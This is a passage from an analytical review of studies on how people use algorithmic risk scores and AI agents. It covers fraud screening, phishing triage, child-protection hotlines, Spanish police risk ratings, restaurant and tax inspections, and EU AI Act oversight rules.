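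The deeper problem is that accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured *percent dollar regret*, the share of possible revenue that a shop loses through wrong decisions. They assumed that an honest customer will eventually spend another three times the value of the present order, so an honest $100 order is worth $400 in all. Rejecting it brings a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 of later business, an average loss of $80. Approving a fraudulent $100 order costs $300, because the shop loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more fraud. The formula is:

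*percent dollar regret = (0.8 × value of honest orders rejected + 3 × value of frauds approved) ÷ (4 × value of all honest orders)*

Suppose three analysts each review ten $100 orders, eight from honest customers and two fraudulent. The shop could earn at most $3,200 from the eight honest customers.

| Mistakes | Accuracy | Loss | Percent dollar regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects two honest orders | 80% | $160 | 5% |
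| Rejects one honest order, approves one fraud | 80% | $380 | 12% |
| Approves both frauds | 80% | $600 | 19% |

All three are equally accurate, but the one who approves both frauds costs the shop almost four times as much as the one who rejects two honest customers. Order size matters too, since approving a $1,000 fraud would have cost $3,000.

This is also a fairer measure of the analysts' value. If every order were the same size and 15% were fraudulent, approving everything would lose about 13% of possible revenue, and rejecting everything would lose 20%. With the score, the analysts lost 8.9%. They were less accurate than a rule that approved every order, but they saved the shop money because they stopped about half the fraud.

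Without the score, the analysts lost 9.5%. The improvement was small and could be due to chance. Most of the gain in accuracy came from rejecting fewer honest orders, a mistake that costs little under this measure. Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other values for the costs and found no significant difference under any of them. This is reassuring because some of the costs were rough guesses. For example, the researchers had no data on how often a rejected customer pays with another card.

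However, the experiment could easily have missed a useful saving. Even if all orders were the same size, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.5 percentage points between two groups of 500 orders. Real orders vary in size, and a few large ones can add to this variation. If the score had cut losses from 9.5% to 7.5%, which most retailers would welcome, the experiment would often have failed to detect it.

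### Where the time went

Most of the time saved with the score may come from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues add ten minutes to an analyst's decision time for each escalated order, to represent the senior analyst's work. Analysts escalated 5.9% of orders without the score and 2.2% with it. If the published averages include the added ten minutes, as the method implies, the drop in escalations accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per order, and the analysts' own time fell only from about 44 seconds to 38.

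Escalating fewer orders saves time if those orders didn't need a second look. The published rates suggest they didn't, since analysts apparently escalated three frauds in each stage, but 26 honest orders without the score and eight with it. These numbers are too small to settle the matter, but they suggest that the score saved more of the senior staff's time than the analysts' time, which a manager would miss by timing only the first review.

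### Real and fake explanations

Explanations did not help the analysts in 2022 and slowed them down. Amarasinghe and colleagues also tested two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random inputs and the other listing irrelevant details such as the last two digits of an internet address or the number of cents in the price.

| What the analysts saw | Percent dollar regret | Fraud caught | Seconds per order | Seconds without the escalation charge |
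|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 9.5 | 49% | 79 | 44 |
| Score | 8.9 | 49% | 51 | 38 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7 | 38% | 67 | 48 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 41% | 66 | 49 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 39% | 58 | 42 |
| Score and random inputs | 9.0 | 39% | 56 | 49 |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7 | 30% | 62 | 53 |

None of the real explanations significantly changed the money lost or the share of fraud caught, compared with the score alone. Fake explanations, which listed random inputs, did about as well. An explanation can only improve a decision through the information it gives about the order, so the real lists probably contained little that the analysts could use.

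The analysts nevertheless felt more confident. They said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the facts alone, 24% with the score, and between 27% and 36% with a real explanation. They were most confident with LIME, which had the highest losses, although that difference in losses could be due to chance. A bank that chose its screen based on investigators' preferences might well have picked LIME.

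With fake explanations, the analysts were about as confident as with the score alone. They also rated the information on screen much lower, even though it still included the same facts and score. They could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a silly one, but their doubts did not lead them to ask for help: they escalated only 1.2% to 1.6% of the orders with fake explanations.

Analysts apparently kept reading the explanations throughout the experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts learned to ignore them, because they were faster with random explanations, which came late, than with SHAP explanations, which came first. But the time added for escalations seems to explain this difference. Without it, analysts spent about 49 seconds on an order with random explanations and 48 with SHAP.

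In interviews, the three fraud analysts described different habits. One used an explanation as a pointer if it fitted with experience. Another ignored explanations that made no sense and worked faster that way, while the third read and double-checked them. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) reports that crime analysts who look for linked offences also often check a model's suggestions by older methods. The fraud analysts wanted reasons they could easily check against other parts of the file, and some record of how accurate similar explanations had been. Their wish for checkable reasons fits the maze experiments described earlier, in which explanations helped only when they made mistakes easy to see.

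*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) used these findings to test whether simulated users could stand in for analysts. Simulation may help in choosing which explanations to try, but the study adds no human decisions to those of the original three people.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the conflicting results mainly to their more realistic design, especially its lower share of fraud and its measure of money lost. Both changes matter, but neither explains why the score reduced accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other.

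The share of fraud in the queue has a large effect on accuracy, but changing it does not reverse the score's effect in either case. If the analysts in 2021 had caught the same proportion of fraud and rejected the same proportion of honest orders in a queue with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been 77% without the score, almost exactly the figure found in 2022, and about 72% with it. The same calculation for the 2022 results in a queue with 50% fraud gives 65% without the score and 69% with it.

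The disagreement also persists under a different measure. If 15% of orders were fraudulent, all orders were the same size and the costs were those used in 2022, the 2021 analysts would have lost about 12% of possible revenue without the score and 14% with it. In the 2021 experiment, the score reduced the share of fraud they caught and increased the share of honest customers they rejected, so their results would be worse with it on almost any measure.

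The share of fraud could also have changed how the analysts behaved. In 2021, about half the orders were fraudulent, but the analysts rejected only 25% without the score and 22% with it. In 2022, when only 15% were fraudulent, they rejected 22% without the score and 17% with it. They seem to have expected about as much fraud as in their usual work, where far fewer than half the orders are fraudulent, and they got no feedback during the experiment. That would explain why they missed so much fraud in 2021, but not why they missed more with the score. Middling scores might have reassured them about some fraudulent orders, but then they should also have rejected fewer honest orders, when in fact they rejected more.

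The option to escalate cannot explain the conflict. Even if the analysts in 2022 had been wrong about every order they escalated, accuracy would still have been higher with the score (80%) than without it (about 71%).

In both experiments, the analysts always saw the facts alone first, then the score, then the explanations, so any effect of practice or tiredness could be mistaken for an effect of what the screen showed. In 2022, they approved 72% of orders without the score, 81% with the score, 83% with SHAP and about 86% with each of the fake explanations, which came last. Some of this could be a gradual drift towards approving, unrelated to what they saw. That makes the score look less impressive, since the analysts still had it in the later stages but caught only 30% to 41% of the fraud, compared with 49% when they first received it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human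 Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) makes the more general point that an experiment's design can bias people's decisions.

The two experiments may differ because the analysts had already completed the earlier one before the 2022 experiment, and the extra practice with the score on screen helped them use it better. The fixed order cannot by itself explain the difference, because both experiments used it.

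Chance could explain much of the disagreement. When both years are compared at the same fraud rate of 15%, the score lowered accuracy by about five points in 2021 and raised it by about six in 2022. If the score's true effect were the same both times, samples of this size would differ by that much roughly one time in 20. That estimate treats every order as independent, but only three people made all the decisions, so if one of them changed approach between stages, a third of the data would change. Amarasinghe and colleagues could randomly assign orders, but not people, to different screens, so even a perfectly precise result would apply only to these three people.

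The narrow review band helps explain why the score had so little effect in either experiment. The retailer's system approved the 82% of orders that scored below 500 out of 1,000 and rejected the 3% that scored above 617, so analysts mostly saw orders with scores in between. Amarasinghe and colleagues also suspect that the model picked up the same signals as the analysts, in which case the score would have added little to what they already knew. Explanations of middling scores are also less useful because they are likely to list reasons both for and against fraud.

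The later experiment is the better guide because it used more orders, a realistic share of fraud and the choices analysts really have. It suggests that a score can save time within a review band without an obvious increase in losses, and that feature attributions are unlikely to add much. The second finding is more credible because Feedzai had little to gain from it. Neither experiment shows what would happen after months of use with regular feedback, which the analysts said they received in their normal work.

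### A randomised trial of a phishing agent

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, which tested an AI agent that gives a verdict as well as reasons. Bono recruited 167 security analysts to review emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files). Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

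Each analyst reviewed 25 emails, of which five were malicious. Bono divided the analysts at random into three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and received no help from the agent.
- The "aware" group (56 people) saw the emails that the agent called malicious first, along with its verdicts and reasons.
- The "blind" group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group, but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

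The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono planted two for each analyst in the aware group: one harmless email labeled malicious and one malicious email labeled harmless. Bono adapted the reasons given for these wrong verdicts from similar emails. The aware group also read that the agent was right in 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones. Analysts who made an honest effort earned $35 to $85, depending on speed and accuracy. A correct verdict on a malicious email was worth four times as many points as one on a harmless email.

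The main result is that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This figure is a calculation, not a measure of how fast they worked through the 25 emails. It assumes that a company lets the agent close every email it considers harmless, so that analysts read only the rest, and that the agent makes no mistakes, as on the original 93 emails. Only 12% of those 93 were malicious, so an analyst without the agent would have to read eight or nine emails to find a malicious one, while an analyst with the agent would read only malicious emails.

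Bono estimates that 83% of the gain comes from automatically removing harmless emails from the queue, and 17% from analysts seeing the agent's verdicts and reasons. The gain shrinks under less favourable assumptions. If 20% of emails are malicious, and the agent catches 80% of them and is right in 80% of its malicious verdicts, analysts find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute as they would without the agent.

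The trial's other main claim is a 77% improvement in accuracy, measured by the *F1 score*. This score combines the share of malicious emails caught with the share of malicious verdicts that are correct, and is 1 when both are perfect. The control group scored 0.53 and the aware group 0.93, again assuming that the agent closes the harmless emails and makes no mistakes.

But an agent that makes no mistakes would score 1.00 without any analysts. When Bono assumes that the agent is right 80% of the time by both measures, it would score 0.80 alone and 0.77 with analysts checking its malicious verdicts. The combination does much better than people alone but no better than the agent alone, so the trial provides no evidence of complementarity on this measure.

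Bono also asked at the start whether analysts with the agent would catch about the same share of malicious emails as unaided analysts, and suggested a margin of three percentage points. Analysts with the less accurate agent caught 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. Adjusting for experience reduced the shortfall to four points, which could be due to chance. Bono concludes that the gain in speed brings no loss of protection, but the shortfall could also be real, and the four-point estimate is outside the suggested margin.

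### Did the analysts rubber-stamp the agent's verdicts?

To find out whether analysts simply accepted the agent's verdicts, Bono compared how the aware and control groups judged the same kinds of email.

| The agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly: analyst also says malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly: analyst also says malicious | 54% | 48% |
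| Harmless, correctly: analyst also says harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly: analyst also says harmless | 46% | 17% |

(The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often people reached the same answer unaided.)

For malicious verdicts, the two groups differed by only six points, whether the agent was right or wrong. Bono concludes that analysts did not accept these verdicts uncritically. That may be right, but each analyst saw only one wrong malicious verdict, so the estimate is rough. The data are consistent with the agent misleading up to about a quarter of the analysts on that email.

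Bono's other evidence is that the aware group spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group. The published table gives times of 2.8 and 1.9 seconds per email, but the totals only add up if these are minutes. A simpler explanation than careful checking is that the aware group saw most of its malicious emails at the start, when people were still getting used to the task, while the control group saw them throughout. The blind group saw emails in the same order as the aware group but without the verdicts, so its times would help separate the two explanations, but the paper does not report them.

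The harmless verdicts had a much larger effect. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the aware group missed it, compared with 17% of the control group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. These misses are errors of omission. The warning that 5% of harmless verdicts were wrong exactly matched the error rate in their queue, but it did not prevent these errors.

The order of the emails may have contributed. After the first five, only one of the remaining 20 was malicious, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. The blind group's results would help separate the effect of the order from that of reading the word "harmless", but the paper compares only the other two groups.

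The aware group's behavior may have been reasonable, because it also raised false alarms on only 14% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 35% for the control group. Analysts told malicious emails from harmless ones almost as well as before but needed more evidence to call one malicious. Among the 20 emails that the agent cleared, its verdicts prevented about four false alarms per analyst and added about 0.3 missed attacks. That is a net benefit under the trial's pay scheme, but not if a missed attack does more than about 14 times as much harm as a false alarm, which it easily could when an attacker needs only one password. Security practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on AI above the risk that it would make things up.

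Bono instead concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent judges harmless has little value, since they tend to agree with those verdicts anyway. The following table applies the trial's rates to 1,000 reported emails, of which 120 are malicious. It assumes that the agent catches 96 of the malicious emails and wrongly flags 24 harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Emails analysts read | Malicious emails found among the 96 flagged | Found among the 24 cleared | Total found |
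|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 1,000 | 79 | 20 | 99 |
| Analysts read everything and see the verdicts | 1,000 | 84 | 13 | 97 |
| Agent closes harmless emails, analysts check the rest | 120 | 84 | 0 | 84 |
| Agent alone | 0 | 96 | 0 | 96 |

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts still found more than half of the emails it had wrongly cleared. If the agent closes emails without review, nobody finds these mistakes. Reading the other 880 emails to recover 13 may not be worth the time, but that depends on what an attack costs. Bono calls the arrangement an optimal balance but does not estimate the cost of a missed attack.

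In the last two rows, analysts checking the flagged emails would reject about 12 correct malicious verdicts while clearing about 11 wrong ones. In the trial's scoring, a correct verdict on a malicious email counted four times as much as one on a harmless email, so by that measure this review would do more harm than good. The same analysts might be more useful reading a sample of the cleared emails without seeing the verdicts, because the control group caught 83% of the planted errors there.

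The planted errors probably make people look more useful than they would be in practice. Bono created them from malicious emails that the agent had recognised. Emails that really fool the agent are likely to be harder for people too, so unaided analysts would probably miss more than 17%. On the other hand, the analysts were working on an unfamiliar company's emails, with a sanitised folder of evidence for each one. A company's own staff could ask the person who reported the email what they had been expecting.

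Bono's employer had an interest in a good result, and the paper's headline figures rely on favourable assumptions, but it also reports misses that count against the company's product. For banks, the closest equivalent to these misses is a low score on a real case. An experiment that tests only whether investigators challenge high scores would not detect the kind of error that increased most with the agent's help in Bono's trial.

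### Other trials with security analysts

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a trial in the same month. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) describes how researchers randomly assigned 148 people in security jobs to investigate two simulated alerts with either ordinary tools or an AI agent from the company Dropzone AI. On the first alert, those with the agent were 45% faster and had an accuracy of 97%, compared with 86% for those without it. On the second, they were 61% faster and had an accuracy of 85%, compared with 81%.

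Dropzone AI, a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance, supported the project behind the Alliance's report *Beyond the Hype* (2025). According to IT Brief New Zealand, the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data and the company did not influence the findings. This is more independent than a vendor testing its own product, but not fully independent. On its web page for the report, the Alliance claims 22% to 29% higher accuracy. Virtualization Review reports improvements of 11 and 4 percentage points, or 13% and 5% in relative terms, so the larger claim needs an explanation.

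The trial suggests that an agent helps investigators stay thorough, a benefit that Bono did not measure. Between the first alert and the second, thoroughness fell by 16% among investigators with the agent and 29% among those without it. If this also happens over a full shift, an agent could be most useful late in the day, when tired investigators would otherwise skip steps.

The trial provides much less evidence about over-reliance. Virtualization Review takes the two groups' equal confidence in their findings as a sign that people were not relying on the agent too much, but people can follow a wrong answer without feeling any surer than usual. The trial also cannot show how often people accept an agent's mistaken conclusion that an alert is harmless, because the alerts had already passed a first review and the participants' job was to confirm a malicious finding.

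Other recent work leaves the same gap. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) compared four styles of explanation for security alerts, but it used artificially generated harmless events and produced the AI's advice from a fixed template. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) followed analysts at a university who used an AI companion on live tickets for part of a fourteen-month study. The setting was realistic, but the study had no randomly chosen group working without the AI, so it cannot show how many attacks the analysts would have caught on their own.

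## What the records of deployed scoring systems show

The records of a scoring system in daily use cover far more decisions than a trial with three analysts or 25 emails per person. But they are hard to interpret, because the score influenced which alerts investigators opened and how long they spent on each one, and the investigators' verdicts are often the only evidence of which alerts were real.

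### How a wrongly closed alert affects the next model

Suppose criminals move money through a company registered three days ago. The bank's model was trained on few such companies and scores the alert 15. An investigator with a deadline looks at the alert for two minutes and closes it, and the bank records it as a false alert. Nobody corrects the entry, because the police never hear about the transfer.

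Because of selective labels, mistakes like this make the model look better than it is. If investigators at the example desk close every low-scoring alert, the ten real cases among them are recorded as false, and the model seems to have found all the laundering.

The damage grows when the bank trains a new model on these records. Suppose 16 of the low alerts involve newly registered companies, including the ten real cases. Most of these 16 alerts are then real, but the records list them all as false. The new model will therefore lower the score for newly registered companies, and may give the next such alert a 5 instead of a 15. Investigators will look at that alert even less, or the bank will close it automatically, and the closure will become training data too.

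High scores can also distort the records. An investigator who sees a score of 92 searches longer, and if that search ends in a report, the bank will count the score as correct whether or not there was a crime.

A bank can break the loop by having investigators examine a random sample of low-scoring alerts without seeing the scores. This is slow because, in the example queue, a sample of 80 low-scoring alerts contains one real case on average, and about one such sample in three contains none.

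Researchers who study deployed systems look for something similar, such as an accident or lottery that changed which scores people saw, or an outcome that neither the score nor the investigators control. They have found both at child-protection hotlines.

### A fault in the hotline's scores

When someone reports a child to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners a score. The tool uses one model to estimate the risk that the county will remove a child from home and another to estimate the risk that someone will report the child again. It converts these risks into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the highest score for any child in the family. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool also flags the call for "mandatory" investigation, and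 the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

For about the first 18 months, many of these scores were wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zeros for information about a family that was on record, so the scores were based on an incomplete history. The county discovered the fault and disclosed it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with those shown on screen. Showing screeners wrong scores on purpose would have been unethical, so the fault offered a rare chance to study how professionals respond to them.

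The researchers first checked whether screeners paid attention to the tool. The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after adopting the tool, probably because it always investigated as many as its staff could handle. But the mix of investigated calls changed, and the share investigated rose from 58% to 71% among families whose correct scores called for a mandatory flag.

They then compared calls with similar displayed scores. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. If screeners had simply followed the score, the two rates would have been the same. The results of the investigations also suggest that screeners chose well. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that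 range.

The result for mandatory flags is less certain. Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged calls but only 57% of those flagged by mistake, even though closing either kind required a supervisor's approval. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) count only 41 mistakenly flagged calls in a later paper with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. If the 57% is based on about that many calls, its margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

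More usefully, the later paper also compares calls that had a mistaken flag with similar calls that had no flag. The mistaken flag seems to have multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 (p = 0.02, which misses the researchers' strict threshold of 0.01). The families investigated because of it were also less likely to need services. Screeners may therefore have followed wrong flags too often, even if they resisted them more than right ones. These would be errors of commission, and the extra step of asking a supervisor may have encouraged them.

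### What the screeners could see

Unlike the model, the screeners knew what the caller had just said about the child and could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct history. A screener who read about three earlier investigations had good reason to doubt a score of 6, even without knowing that the model had counted none.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also note that many screeners had learned to judge calls before the tool existed. Newer staff may judge less independently. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had decided cases without the tool. Closer agreement is not necessarily worse, but it gives a team less protection when the scores are wrong. A bank whose experienced investigators retire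 may not discover that it has lost this protection until the scoring system fails.

The tool gave no reasons for its scores. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, because a screener could have noticed that the family's history was missing. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the list might equally have persuaded screeners they did not need to look at the original records.

The evidence has an important limit because the fault did not occur at random. Fogliato and colleagues compared calls with the same correct score and found that screeners were more likely to investigate those with a displayed score that was too low. The fault probably tended to affect families in greater danger, which screeners recognised from other information, since the low score itself cannot have caused the difference. Screeners might have investigated even more of these families if the displayed score had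 been right. The study is therefore good evidence that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but it cannot measure how much a low score discouraged them from investigating.

### Racial disparities and a corrected dataset

Allegheny's records also allow a comparison between screeners who use the tool and the tool deciding alone. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. The gap in the screeners' actual decisions was 9 points.

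The county then told the researchers that they had used the wrong data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, repeated the work with a corrected dataset, which gives these figures:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
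| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, mandatory flags only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

The main finding holds, although the comparison is not quite even. The rule for scores of 15 or more would select about 59% of these children for investigation, while screeners investigated 47%. But a rule that selected only children with a mandatory flag would lead to far fewer investigations and still produce a larger gap than the screeners did. Fogliato and colleagues kept the number of investigations the same and found a gap of 15 points for the tool alone and 9 for screeners using it.

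The first two rows of the table show that the gap was almost the same before the tool arrived as afterwards, so screeners mostly prevented a disparity that full automation would have created. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compare changes over time between groups of calls and reach a more favourable conclusion, that the tool reduced racial disparities in screening. Two of the three helped to develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

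Screeners often departed from the score. Cheng and colleagues report that supervisors closed the calls of 21% of children with a mandatory flag. The paper's original figures also imply that screeners disagreed with the imagined rule about roughly 36% of children. The 36% figure overstates deliberate disagreement because the analysis used corrected scores, while screeners had sometimes seen incorrect ones. In interviews, some screeners said they discounted scores they thought relied too heavily on a family's past contact with public services, which is more common among Black families.

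It is much harder to establish whether these departures were right. Cheng and colleagues counted an investigation as correct if the county removed the child within two years or somebody reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and screeners for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool alone was right for 48.4% and screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which was more accurate.

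Even perfect data would not settle whether the tool or the screener was right, because the decision affects the outcome. Suppose the tool recommends an investigation and the screener closes the call. Without a visit, the county is less likely to discover a reason to remove the child, so the screener is more likely to look right in the records. But a second report is also more likely when nobody has visited, and that would make the screener look wrong. As Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, the records cannot show what would have happened after the opposite decision.

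### A lottery for the score

A randomised trial in a large Colorado county avoided this problem by following children into hospital records. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) covers 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. A lottery decided whether staff could see each family's score, and families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

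In this county, a team of about five people met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. The team heard the full allegation, looked up the score, and then discussed the family until everyone agreed. The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated the risk that the county would place the child in foster care within two years. It was based mainly on the household's past contact with child protection and ignored the new allegation. Teams did not have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

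Grimon and Mills measured harm by counting six kinds of hospital visit that can point to abuse or neglect. The table shows the average number of visits per child, counted from 30 days after the report.

| Type of visit | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (such as emergencies) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
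| Drug or alcohol exposure or abuse | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |

All six fell, but none of the declines was statistically significant at the 5% level. An equally weighted index of all six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is just significant (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county placed in foster care scored 0.46 higher on the index than other children. The effect was strongest at the extreme. About 1.5% of children were in the worst 1% of the whole sample without the score, compared with 0.6% with it.

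These results are promising but fragile. The researchers chose the six measures before the trial, but not the index that combines them or the test for the worst 1%. The true effect on the index could be anywhere from almost zero to twice the estimate. The trial found no clear effect on later reports or on placements in foster care, though it was too small to detect even a large change in placements. Some families won the lottery, but their scores were temporarily unavailable when the team met. Reassuringly, their children fared about the same as those in the group without scores.

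### Why the score might have helped

Teams with the score did not investigate more families than teams without it. They also did not investigate more of the children with high scores, which is surprising if they used the score as a prediction. Both groups investigated high-scoring children at nearly the same rate as low-scoring children, partly because the law and the new allegation often determine whether an investigation is possible. Many high-scoring families had also been investigated recently.

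Grimon and Mills think that the score changed what the teams talked about. Someone who already has a summary of a family's history can spend less time looking for it and more time considering whether the new allegation shows that something has changed. The teams' notes give some support for this. When teams had the score, they mentioned siblings or custody about 7% more often in their notes, and used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate" 6.5% more often. Almost all of the reduction in harm came from cases in which the notes expressed uncertainty, which made up roughly half of the total.

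Their choices also seem to have improved. Children the teams chose not to investigate later suffered less harm if the team had seen the score (by 0.06 standard deviations, p < 0.10). Investigators, who did not see the score, found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had used it, compared with 6% otherwise. The second finding is especially useful because it does not depend on what happened after the investigation.

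This explanation requires the investigations to have been very effective. The lottery gave both groups the same average risk at the start. If the 70% of children whom teams left alone were safer by 0.06, the 30% they investigated must have been at greater risk by about 0.14. Yet the published averages imply that these investigated children ended up slightly better off than those in the group without scores. Investigations and the services that followed would have had to prevent all of the additional harm. That is possible, but the need for such a large effect suggests that the true benefit is smaller than the estimate.

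If the explanation is right, it fits the theory of when a person and a model complement each other. The score summarised old records, and the teams had new information that the model lacked. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, received a second opinion on an image they had already read. This suggests that when a bank investigator's main job is to find out about the latest transfer, a score based on the customer's history would help more than one that already includes the transfer.

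Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than a rule that automatically followed it would have. The law did not permit such a rule, so no group in the trial used one, and this estimate deserves less confidence than the comparison based on the lottery.

The findings on race need even more caution. Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, and with it, the difference largely disappeared. But only about 170 of the children were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Gaps in harm between richer and poorer children, and between ethnic groups, also appeared to shrink by half or more. An earlier version of the paper described those reductions as highly significant because of a software error. The corrected estimates could be due to chance.

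### Where people rarely override, or override without benefit

Police in Spain seem to depart from their score much less often than the hotline screeners do. VioGén, which the Interior Ministry introduced in 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer another attack. An officer answers a list of questions, the system sets a risk level, and the level determines how much protection the police provide. Officers can raise the level but not lower it. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas Foundation, 2022) reported that officers kept the system's level in about 95% of cases.

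The New York Times article *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe* (2024) examined a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. The system had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These were errors of omission that officers did not prevent when they accepted the ratings. But the deaths do not show that officers would have done better without the system. Most women who report violence receive a low rating, so many of those killed will have had one even if the ratings are informative.

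It is also unclear whether officers were right in the other 5% of cases. Raising the level brings more protection, which can prevent the attack that would have proved the officer right. Officers may only raise the level, so they can correct a dangerous underestimate, but they have to justify doing more work. An officer with many cases may find it easier to agree with the system.

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) examines a US city department that tested two ways of ranking restaurants by their likely violations. One used only the average number of past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used online reviews. Both predicted violations considerably better than the health inspectors did, which suggests that even simple data can help. But inspectors often overrode the rankings, and their decisions did not improve.

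The inspectors made these departures partly to pursue other aims of the department, which a ranking by likely violations leaves out. For example, an inspector might sensibly visit a nearby restaurant first to save travelling time. However, Kim and colleagues find that the overrides did not substantially improve results on those other aims either. A better model would not have solved this problem, because the inspectors were already leaving much of the existing models' accuracy unused.

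Freedom to override is normal in this kind of work. For *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2022), an early draft of the same research, Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues interviewed 29 departments, all of which left considerable discretion over the decision. That freedom helped at the Allegheny hotline, where screeners had information about the child that the model lacked. Before giving investigators similar freedom, a bank could ask them to record why they override scores, then check which reasons led to real cases.

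Tax inspectors in Senegal may have been right to resist a simple risk-scoring formula for choosing which firms to audit. In an experiment covering the annual audit programme, inspectors chose half of the firms and the formula chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports that the formula's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than those the inspectors chose, and detected 47% less tax evasion. Another summary of the same working paper gives 18 points and 89%. The size of the shortfall is therefore uncertain, but the inspectors' choices did better in both versions.

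The 17 or 18 points measure how much more often inspectors failed to carry out the formula's audits than their own, so they are not a complete override rate. The shortfall also does not prove that the formula chose badly. Inspectors may have known things about local firms that were missing from the tax records, but they may also have searched less hard in firms they had not chosen, and the results include only the evasion they found. An alert desk has the same problem when it compares cases that investigators picked with cases that a model assigned to them. A bank could separate the two explanations by mixing both kinds of case in one queue without telling investigators how each was selected.

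### When the law treats a score as a decision

European law directly addresses over-reliance, but it may not apply to many alert desks. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and to disregard or override the system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since Skitka's training on automation bias did not reduce errors of omission. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police systems that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which appears to cover VioGén. It also includes credit scoring but excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank's fraud score will usually fall outside Article 14 unless another item on the list covers it. An amending law that took effect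 in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses on this list and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

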